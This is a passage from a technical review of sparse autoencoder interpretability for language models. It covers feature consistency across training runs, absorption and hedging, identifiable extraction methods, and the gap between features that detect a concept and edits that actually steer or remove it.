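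Many of the unmatched features look good. In one Pythia run, a feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1). Its closest available partner in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of longer words. An operator could use the first run's dictionary to try to edit how the model handles those citations, but would see no sign in the second run's dictionary that the edit was possible.

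The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine runs, and the least frequently active in only one. This fits the synthetic results, although some frequent features were also unmatched. Agreement between runs fell as the dictionary grew or as more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

These figures don't hold in every setup. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that 94% of features matched between SAEs of the same size on GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI. Their SAEs were mostly smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and features had to match only on decoder directions. The type of SAE makes a difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other runs. On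 GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the features in their ReLU SAEs were unstable, compared with about 10% for a TopK SAE with 64 active features. The ReLU SAEs also reconstructed activations less accurately, with explained variance of 0.83–0.86 compared with 0.89.

TopK is the best of the four SAE types at finding known directions, but it is less consistent than ReLU on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues left plain ReLU SAEs out of their synthetic test, so there is no direct comparison of how well the two find known directions. ReLU's greater consistency doesn't mean it is more accurate, because the L1 penalty may lead every run to the same distorted answer.

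### Larger dictionaries and more data

If a small dictionary misses concepts, a larger one would ideally add them while keeping the smaller one's features. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, a technique they call stitching. They added a feature from the large SAE to the small one and measured the reconstruction error. The error falls if the feature carries information that the small SAE lacked, and rises if the small SAE already represented that information, because the added feature duplicates it.

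In one comparison of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features had no close match among the smaller SAE's 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched features to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. Many of the remaining features were finer versions of features in the smaller SAE, but some resembled several of those features at once, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them.

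The sparsity requirement favours features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each colour-shape pair, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, but it has no feature for "blue". Removing blue requires ablating three features, which also removes the shapes of blue objects.

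To look for such combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the right feature out of five, it succeeded 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is incomplete.

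A larger dictionary therefore changes what an edit does as well as which edits are available. Clamping an "Einstein" feature would also push down whatever it shares with other scientists and other Germans. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible when the task has a good test. (For unlearning, the best size is an empirical matter too.)

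More training data helps, but reconstruction scores capture little of the benefit. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but the features were not, as the results for Gemma-2-2B show. The criterion for matching features is the same as Paulo and Belrose's.

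| Training tokens | BatchTopK features matched | ReLU features matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Looser matching finds much more agreement. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Features paired at that level of similarity can respond to unrelated things. In the ReLU SAEs, a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code, at a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In the example pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

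Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, dictionaries trained from different seeds might agree even less. The reference is only one trained SAE, so a match shows that the two SAEs agree but doesn't establish that either feature is correct.

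More data alone is unlikely to close the gap. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features, but the proof assumes that the features are identifiable and that training finds the best solution. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

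### Splitting

Some disagreements between dictionaries follow recognisable patterns, and each pattern affects editing differently. The mildest is feature splitting, in which several features share one concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found separate features for tokens with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L".

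An operator who ablates only the lower-case feature to remove "starts with L" will miss the capitalised words, and a test on lower-case words alone would make the edit look complete. Once the operator has found both features, they can simply ablate both to cover the whole concept. To find such pairs, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on one feature, then on two, and so on, and look for a jump in accuracy. Adding the second feature produced a clear jump for "L" but hardly any for "N".

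They don't regard splitting as necessarily a problem, and it can even be useful for editing. A dictionary with separate features for upper and lower case lets the operator choose to edit only one of them, which a single feature wouldn't allow.

### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to track whether a token starts with S. It was active on most tokens that do, but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

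The specific feature also carried the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation.

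Sparsity is again the cause. Let a₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and a₂ the direction for whatever else the model represents about "short", with values z₁ and z₂. As with music and jazz earlier, the activation can be regrouped:

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ − z₂)a₁ + z₂(a₁ + a₂)

If z₁ = z₂, the first term on the right vanishes. Because "short" always starts with S, one active feature can replace two with no loss of accuracy, so the training loss falls. In a small artificial example, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered four independent directions perfectly, but absorption appeared once one direction could be active only when another was.

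The table below shows what the standard edits do after absorption when both values are 1. Each pair of numbers gives the amounts of "starts with S" and "short" in the activation.

| Edit | On "sing" | On "short" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ablate the "starts with S" feature | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ablate the "short" feature | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Clamp the "starts with S" feature to −3 | (−3, 0) | (−2, 1) |

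Ablating the general feature has no effect on "short", because the feature's value is already zero on that word. Clamping the feature to a negative value does affect "short", unless the operator clamps only where the feature is active, which is a natural way to limit side effects. Ablating the specific feature also removes information about the first letter that the operator meant to keep.

For unlearning, the worry is that a general "dangerous pathogens" feature might not activate on the best-known pathogens because each has a feature of its own. The general feature would then miss the cases that matter most. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature is not evidence that the information is absent.

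Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes over. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

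### Hedging

Narrower dictionaries suffer less from absorption but more from hedging, in which an SAE mixes correlated concepts together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when the SAE has too few features for the concepts in its data. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from sparsity.

Their simplest case has one feature available for two concepts at right angles. The second concept occurs only alongside the first, in 20% of cases. An operator would want the feature to represent the first concept and ignore the second. But squared error punishes one large mistake more than several small ones, so tilting the feature slightly towards the second concept reduces the total. If the feature's direction makes an angle θ with the first concept, the average squared length that it captures is

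0.8 cos²θ + 0.2 (cos θ + sin θ)²

This is largest when tan 2θ = 0.5, or θ ≈ 13°, where the second concept's share is 0.24 times the first's. In the trained SAE, the second concept's share was about a quarter of the first's.

Ablating a feature with the direction (0.97, 0.24) also changes the second concept. If only the first concept is present, the activation (1, 0) becomes about (0.06, −0.24), so the edit introduces a negative amount of the second concept, which was absent. If both are present, (1, 1) becomes (−0.18, 0.71), and the second concept loses nearly 30% of its strength. Steering with the feature would add some of the second concept every time. When two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature contains the second with a negative sign, so strengthening one weakens the other.

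To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features on Gemma-2-2B, then added one feature and continued training. The new feature was active on web-page code that links to a style sheet. The old feature that lost the largest component of the new direction was active on "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links but has other uses. Editing the "rel" feature before the addition would therefore probably have disturbed the model's handling of style sheets as well.

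Hedging became much milder as dictionaries grew, but every SAE tested, with up to 65,536 features, still showed some. Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, so changing the size reduces one fault and worsens the other. The same tradeoff occurs within a single Matryoshka SAE, where the small inner portions reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### The case for features that recur

The most encouraging evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Ablating random sets of stable features had a much larger effect on both reconstruction and the model's predictions than ablating sets of unstable features four times as large. The unstable sets were larger to compensate for those features being active less often. Unstable features mostly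 tracked surface details such as fragments of words.

Many of the unstable features may also reflect different choices of axes within the same region of activation space. These features spanned nearly the same region in each run, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 80 directions were spread over the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run but the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was somewhat consistent across runs.

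On this view, an operator can use stable features individually and treat unstable ones as a group, since an edit to the whole group doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Using stable features individually seems reasonable as a starting point. Treating unstable ones as a group is harder, because in GPT-2 they spread over an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions. Removing all those dimensions would wreck the model, so an operator would need to find much smaller groups. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

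The finding that unstable features matter little is also based on an average over ordinary text. A feature for a rare hazardous subject could have almost no effect on average prediction error and still be the one an operator needs.

Recurrence does rule out some features that only seem meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, many features still received convincing automatic descriptions, but the share that recurred fell sharply. A feature that recurs is therefore more likely to reflect something the model has learned.

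A feature that recurs across separate training runs may not represent a single concept. The runs can all merge concepts that always occur together, and they are likely to share absorption and hedging errors, because both lower the training loss. Recurrence also does not confirm that a feature's label is correct, or that changing the feature will change the model's behaviour as expected.

Finally, comparing dictionaries cannot reveal concepts that all of them lack. The synthetic results suggest that every run is likely to miss the same rare concepts. If so, the dictionaries can match closely and still contain no feature for the knowledge that someone wants to remove.

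## Extraction methods that come with guarantees

Some researchers have responded to these problems by designing extraction methods around identifiability theorems. One learns from the differences between texts, another modifies the SAE, and a third uses datasets filtered for chosen concepts. The theorems all describe an ideal solution, which a trained network may not reach.

### Learning from differences between texts

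An SAE has to account for every concept in an activation, and there may be far more concepts than the activation has dimensions. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) account only for the difference between two activations. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shape and the object, which the phrases share, and leaves the changes in opening adjective, colour and texture. The method doesn't need labels showing which concepts changed.

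Suppose that h = A c, where c lists the values of all the concepts and each column of A is one concept's direction. Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, and let A_V contain only their columns. Then the difference between the activations in any pair is

Δh = A Δc = A_V Δc_V

because every other entry of Δc is zero. A can have many more columns than rows, as superposition suggests, as long as A_V doesn't.

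A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes Δh as a list of estimated concept changes u, with one entry for each concept in V, and then rebuilds Δh:

u = r(Δh) = W_e(Δh − b_d) + b_e

q(u) = W_d u + b_d

Unlike an SAE, it has no cutoff function. If the columns of A_V are linearly independent, a single matrix recovers the changes exactly, so there is no hard search for the encoder to approximate. The training problem is to

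minimise E‖Δh − q(r(Δh))‖² subject to E‖r(Δh)‖₀ ≤ β

The L0 norm counts the nonzero entries, so β is a budget for the average number of changes per pair.

### From mixtures to single concepts

The proof has two stages. The first ignores the budget and makes three assumptions:

- **Linearity.** Activations are linear in the concepts, so h = A c.
- **Room.** The columns of A_V are linearly independent. V therefore can't contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B.
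- **Variety.** The changes in the data span the whole space of varying concepts.

Under these assumptions, a decoder equal to A_V can reconstruct every difference perfectly, so any optimal solution must too. The decoder's columns must therefore span the same space as those of A_V, so W_d = A_V L for some invertible matrix L.

That isn't enough for steering. Column k of the decoder is L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + …, where a₁, a₂, … are the true concept directions, so adding it to an activation could change every concept in V.

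The second stage sets β to the true average number of changes and adds a fourth assumption, which has two parts. For each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must, between them, change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Under these conditions L can only reorder and rescale the columns. (In terms of the intersection theorem, the first three assumptions leave every invertible matrix as a possible ambiguity, and sparsity removes the mixtures.)

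For example, suppose that a third of the pairs change only tense, a third change only sentiment and a third change both. The true average is 4/3 changes per pair. Another encoder could record the change in tense, t, and the sum t + s, where s is the change in sentiment. This encoder also allows perfect reconstruction, but a pair that changes only tense has two nonzero entries, so the average rises to 5/3, which exceeds the budget. Any other mixture has the same problem, because an entry that combines several concepts is nonzero whenever any one of them changes.

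This argument can fail when changes have a fixed size. If t = 1 and s = −1 whenever both concepts change, the sum is zero in those pairs and the rival's average drops back to 4/3. The rival's first decoder column is then a_t − a_s, so using it to raise tense would also lower sentiment. Joshi and colleagues state that changes with finitely many possible values violate their assumption. Yet many of the contrasts people want to steer, including the language and gender switches in their own tests, look much more like on/off changes than continuous ones. The argument can still hold for some changes of fixed size. If tense and sentiment move in the same direction in half of the joint changes, the rival's average is 1.5 and the budget excludes it again.

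When there are three or more concepts, no pair has to change just one of them. For example, pairs that change tense and sentiment, pairs that change sentiment and formality, and pairs that change tense and formality are together enough to separate all three concepts. When only two concepts vary, some pairs must change only the first and others only the second.

Once the ambiguity is down to order and scale, each decoder column is a steering vector. If column k equals λa_j, then

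h + λa_j = A(c + λe_j)

where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The result is the activation that the model would have if concept j rose by λ and nothing else changed. The theorem doesn't reveal which concept that is, or the size and sign of λ. Joshi and colleagues suggest trying each column in turn and reading the text that the model generates.

### What training solves instead

The theorem concerns the L0 norm, which counts nonzero entries. Gradient methods can't easily minimise a count, so the researchers limit the L1 norm instead. This can change which solution is optimal.

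Suppose that 90% of pairs change tense and sentiment together by nearly equal amounts of about 1, 5% change only tense, and 5% change only sentiment. Suppose also that the two directions are perpendicular and the decoder's columns have length one. With the true columns, the average L1 norm is 1.9. If we replace the tense column with one halfway between tense and sentiment, that column explains most of a joint change by itself. The average L1 norm then falls to about 1.5, but the average number of nonzero entries rises from 1.9 to 1.95. The L0 budget would therefore rule out the mixed column, while any L1 limit loose enough to allow the true columns would also allow the mixed one.

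Concepts that usually change together are therefore a risk in practice, even when the data satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also requires the right β and number of concepts.

### How well the trained versions recovered concepts

On artificial data that met the assumptions, SSAEs recovered the concepts almost perfectly. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed in a pair, they had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.993, compared with 0.769 for a similar model without the sparsity limit. The MCC is the highest average absolute correlation that can be reached by matching each concept with a learned entry, and a perfect score is 1.

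For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared SSAEs with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the concept labels.

| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words in English and either French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
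| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (short biographies) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's advantage is clearest on the two related language changes. SAEs that the researchers trained from scratch scored 0.50–0.55 there, so the weaker performance isn't specific to Gemma Scope. On natural text the SSAE's advantage is smaller, and for refusal it is well within the variation between runs. Labels still help a great deal when available. In the smaller Pythia-70M, the SSAE scored 0.43 on sycophancy, the lowest of the five unsupervised methods.

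To test steering, the researchers held out pairs that differ in one concept and measured the cosine between the steering vector and the actual change in activation. SSAEs generally did better than the alternatives, especially on the related language changes. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations transferred to words for household objects. On those words, vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

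To test the effect on generated text, they took the SSAE column that correlated most strongly with gender labels in Bias in Bios and added it at Gemma's last layer. Prompts about chief executives and physicists then produced more female pronouns, and at lower strengths than with Gemma Scope. But this was a fairly easy test, because no layers follow the last one, so the vector acts almost directly on the scores for the next word and can make "she" or "her" more likely. At the highest strength, at least two of the published samples switched into Japanese at the pronoun, so the edit affected more than gender.

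Most of these experiments used the last layer, but steering often targets middle layers, so Joshi and colleagues also tested their method at different depths in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The cosine similarity with the target change was highest at the last layer and almost as high around layers 13–15, with lower values in between. At the last layer, it was also consistently higher than in the smaller model. These results suggest that SSAEs can find useful directions in the middle of a model, although the comparison didn't cover the text generated by the steered model.

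### A more stable sparse autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues keep the ordinary setting, with single activations and more features than dimensions, and ask when two training runs must agree. Their theorem treats activations as lying on a curved surface rather than filling a flat space. The SAE covers this surface with flat patches, each the span of the k features that are active together. Besides the three conditions given earlier (low reconstruction error, clearly different directions for features that occur together, and varied combinations), the theorem requires the data to sample the surface densely enough to determine each patch.

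With two active features at a time, each patch is part of a plane. Because the feature directions are distinct, planes with different features lie at a clear angle to each other. If the first SAE uses one plane for a group of varied activations, the second SAE must have a plane that passes close to many of them, so the two planes nearly coincide. Two planes in the first SAE that share exactly one feature cross along that feature's direction. Their counterparts in the second SAE must cross along nearly the same line, so they share a feature with nearly the same direction. Repeating this for every feature matches the two dictionaries, up to order and sign.

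The allowed error is very small. Even if the features on every pair of patches were perfectly perpendicular, the theorem would require

ε ≤ ζ / (24√k)

Here ε is the largest reconstruction error, and ζ measures how varied the activations on a patch are. For activations of length one, ζ can't exceed about 1, so with 40 active features the guarantee requires an error of at most roughly 0.7% of an activation's length. On Pythia-160M, the trained models' typical error was about 40%, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. But the bound may be much stricter than necessary, since on artificial data, runs of the best model agreed almost perfectly despite a typical error of about 3%.

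Nelson and colleagues address three sources of instability to bring practice closer to the theory. The first is that TopK features are usually non-negative, so dictionaries tend to contain pairs of opposite directions, which waste capacity and violate the condition on distinct features. Their remedy, AbsTopK, keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. Because negative values can then occur on ordinary text, editing the model by clamping a feature below zero may strengthen an opposite property as well as suppress the original one.

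The second source is overlap between features that are active together, which they reduce by adding the check described earlier to the training loss. The third is the encoder, which is too simple to find the best sparse explanation. They replace its single step with five, each of which corrects the previous estimate:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(M z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(h − b))

where M and W are learned matrices, b is an offset and z⁽⁰⁾ = 0.

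The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time. Overlap is the share of active features that two runs have in common after matching. The mismatch in feature values is relative to their overall size, and lower is better. The artificial data have 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| Version | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Value mismatch, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
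| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 11% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 49% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.177 |
| With the overlap penalty | 49% | 53% | 0.26 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder | 99.7% | 38% | 0.30 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full version nearly eliminates the disagreement. On Pythia-160M, all of the improvement in overlap comes from allowing negative values. The full version has slightly less overlap than plain TopK, although its feature values agree better. Since the five-step encoder also has the lowest reconstruction error, Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is training, which reaches different good solutions from different starting points.

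Better agreement between runs also didn't bring better edits. In one benchmark test, researchers remove a misleading association from a classifier by setting features to zero. Plain TopK scored 0.381, the version with negative values 0.330 and the full version 0.293. Nelson and colleagues point out that this test may favour TopK, since zero clearly means "absent" only when features can't be negative. A second test measures whether zeroing features for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact. The full version and TopK scored almost the same on it, at 0.044 and 0.043.

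### Recovering concepts chosen in advance

Someone who wants to steer or suppress a few particular concepts may not need a whole dictionary. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to recover a chosen set of concepts from filtered data. The method combines a broad base dataset with several concept-conditional ones, each weighted towards examples where certain concepts have certain values. One might contain mostly formal passages, and another mostly formal passages about law.

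They assume that each example comes from a hidden vector z through some one-to-one, differentiable function, which may be highly nonlinear. A concept is a linear measurement of z, written ⟨a, z⟩. Filtering for the value b is imprecise, with Gaussian noise of variance σ², so it changes the density of z from p(z) to

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ²)

If we filter twice for the same concept, at values b₁ and b₂, and compare the two datasets, we get

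ln p_b₁(z) − ln p_b₂(z) = ((b₁ − b₂)/σ²)⟨a, z⟩ + constant

The base density p(z) and the squared term both cancel, so a classifier that perfectly distinguishes the two datasets must compute the concept's value, up to scale and an offset. Because p(z) cancels, the theorem needs no assumption about how common the concepts are in the base data or how they occur together.

For n concepts, the base dataset and n + 1 filtered ones are typically enough. Five concepts would take seven datasets in total, even if z had 1,000 dimensions, whereas recovering all of z would usually take about 1,000 datasets. The concepts must be linearly independent, and the filters must vary enough. In particular, for any two concepts, some dataset must filter for the first but not the second. Researchers don't need to know in advance which concepts each dataset filters for, since the proof shows that this can be recovered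 too.

Networks trained to tell the filtered datasets from the base one reached MCC scores of 0.86–0.98 in synthetic tests with two to four concepts in spaces of three to eight dimensions. To study truthfulness in LLaMA-7B, Rajendran and colleagues assumed that the model already represented it linearly and used differences between the activations for true and false answers, so this experiment didn't test the theorem. They argue that if the pairs are varied enough, everything unrelated to truth averages out. That works for random variation, but a systematic difference, such as true answers being more cautious, would remain in the average.

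The new method gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current question. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 25.7% without steering to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for a plain average. But it also moved the model's output probabilities further from the original, with a divergence of 0.41 compared with 0.27 for the plain average.

The guarantee covers reading a concept's value but doesn't fully determine how to change it. If the concept is the first coordinate of a three-dimensional z, adding either (1, 0, 0) or (1, 5, −2) to z raises the concept's value by 1. The second vector also changes two properties that nobody filtered for, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

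### How well the assumptions fit real text

The SSAE theorem depends most on linearity. If a model represents a concept as a position on a circle, the same small step forward points in opposite directions on opposite sides of the circle, so no single column can represent both. Joshi and colleagues mainly use the last layer because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there. Nelson and colleagues' flat patches can follow a curve, but each direction is accurate only near its own patch. Rajendran and colleagues allow curved relationships between concepts and data, but they have to learn a function that undoes them.

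An SSAE can't separate concepts that always change together, and the more stable SAE can't separate concepts that always occur together. But well-chosen pairs of passages could help an SSAE separate the directions for hierarchical concepts such as jazz and music. For example, a passage about jazz and an otherwise similar one about opera differ in whether they are about jazz, but both are about music.

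Joshi and colleagues say that any two randomly chosen texts will do, without careful pairing, but their theorem makes this hard to accept for broad collections of text. A concept counts as unchanged only if it has exactly the same value in both texts, which for random passages will mostly happen when it is absent from both. Across a large corpus, nearly every concept will change in some pair, so V will contain nearly all of them. The room assumption then holds only if there are no more concepts than dimensions, which is the restriction that learning from differences was supposed to avoid.

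Concepts with several values cause a less obvious problem. One of the SSAE datasets describes objects by shape, colour and type, with ten options for each. The researchers count every contrast between two options as a separate concept, which gives 135 in total. These contrasts can't be linearly independent, because changing red to blue and then blue to green is the same as changing red to green. Each property has only nine independent contrasts, so the three have 27 in total. Good results on this dataset would be encouraging, but the theorem can't explain them.

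The number of concepts in ordinary text is also unknown, and an encoder that is too large recovers them less well. On five datasets, SSAEs of the right size had MCC scores of 0.93–0.99, while larger ones scored 0.69–0.76. Yet the larger ones produced steering vectors that were closer to the real changes in activation. They may have split concepts across several entries without mixing them, and they also offer more columns to choose from. Joshi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the lower scores meant more entanglement, and concluded that MCC alone isn't enough to identify which representation will steer reliably.

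## Why a feature that detects a concept may not control it

Most measures of concept recovery show whether a feature's value tracks a concept in ordinary text. Operators usually choose which features to edit on the same basis, by looking for ones that are active when the concept is present. But steering and unlearning depend on how editing the feature changes the model's output, and a feature that detects a concept well can have almost no effect on that output.

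### What natural text leaves undetermined

A very small network shows the problem. For any input x, its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. Suppose an observer can see the activations and outputs for any number of inputs, but not the formula. The output always equals both the first and third entries, so the observer can't tell which of them the network uses. The second entry is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to a rule fits the observations just as well, and the observer can't work out how raising it by 1 would change the output. The output would actually rise by 2, but the observations are equally consistent with a rise of 100 or a fall of 7.

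Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Let H be the activations for a prompt, F(H) an output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and Δ(H) the change that an edit makes to H. They define the intervention attribution of the edit as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where E is an average over prompts and the gradient ∇F(H) gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each entry of H. This is the first-order effect of the edit, meaning the effect it would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate.

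Let V be the space spanned by the differences between naturally occurring activations. Take any vector ζ at right angles to V and any natural activation h₁, and define

F′(H) = F(H) + ζ · (H − h₁)

F′ gives the same output as F on every natural prompt, because H − h₁ lies in V and the added term is zero. But the attribution under F′ differs from the attribution under F by ζ times the average edit. Unless the average edit lies entirely inside V, we can choose ζ to give the attribution any value. Correlations, differences between class averages and linear probe coefficients depend only on natural activations and outputs, so they are the same under F and F′ and cannot determine the size or sign of the edit's effect.

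The theorem is less informative about a model whose weights are available, since anyone with the weights can compute the gradient directly. It also doesn't apply if natural text varies in every direction that the edit uses. In Guo and colleagues' tests, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences among them spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. A larger sample would cover more dimensions, but a ten-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 23,040 activation entries at a single layer.

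### Three sources of error in a probe

A correlation only ranks features. To get a prediction about an edit, Guo and colleagues use a linear probe, which regresses the output on the activation's projection along the feature's direction at the last token. The slope implies a certain change in output for a given edit. They prove that this prediction misses the attribution by exactly

prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

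The Stein residual comes from curvature. Suppose a feature's value is close to 0 on half the prompts and close to 10 on the rest. The output is 0 in the low group and 1 in the high group, and it changes only as the feature's value goes from 4 to 6. The probe fits a slope of 0.1 per unit, but a small push in either group doesn't change the output.

The omitted-variable term arises when an edit changes one variable but not others that normally change with it. In the small network, the first entry always equals the output, so a probe on that entry has a slope of 1. Raising the first entry alone has no effect because the output depends on the third entry, which the edit leaves unchanged. The same error occurs across token positions. If a feature is active only on earlier tokens, a probe at the last token predicts that ablating it will do nothing. Feature splitting and absorption can add to this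 term because they spread a concept over features that vary together.

The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation and clamping, where the size of the edit differs from prompt to prompt. For example, a feature might have a value of 4 on a quarter of prompts and 0 on the rest, and an output's sensitivity to it might be 0.5 when it is active and −0.1 when it isn't. The average value is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.05, so multiplying the averages suggests that ablation lowers the output by 0.05. The true first-order effect is a fall of 0.5, because the feature is active on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. Fixed steering edits don't have this problem because they are the same size on every prompt. For ablations, Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the part based on averages in 17–52% of their estimates, depending on the model.

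### How well gradients predict real edits

The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each model and eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. Features were selected using FDFI, a feature-importance statistic that accounts for dependence between features. For the selected features, the median attribution was only 3–5% of the size of the probe's slope. In a separate test on features with large probe slopes, small steering edits had almost exactly the effect that the attribution predicted.

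Guo and colleagues then ablated features one at a time. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient on the same prompt predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance largely because it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as a miss. Probes that average over all positions rarely have this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases and were close to chance on the two Gemma models.

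In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. The gradients predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required the attribution-based choice to do better, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common the gap is.

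One experiment compared methods of selecting features by choosing sets of up to ten on some prompts and ablating them on others. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than ablating those chosen by correlation, a rank test, or the probe's slope. The attribution sets also had a larger average effect than FDFI's sets in 23 combinations, but that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks.

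Gradients are less useful for strong edits. When Guo and colleagues steered by one standard deviation of a feature's natural variation, the feature with the largest attribution was the most influential candidate in all 28 combinations. When they steered by the feature's largest observed activation, this held in 16 combinations, and at five times that strength it held in only 5, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Summing the gradients of several features can also mispredict their combined effect. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed gradients for each of two sets of ten features predicted that ablating the set would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely. Attribution is good for shortlisting features, but the operator still has to test the actual edit at its intended strength.

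### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use a test that needs less compute and no gradients. They pass a feature's direction through the model's final step, a technique called the logit lens, to list the 20 tokens the feature would promote most. They then compare this list with the feature's behaviour in two ways.

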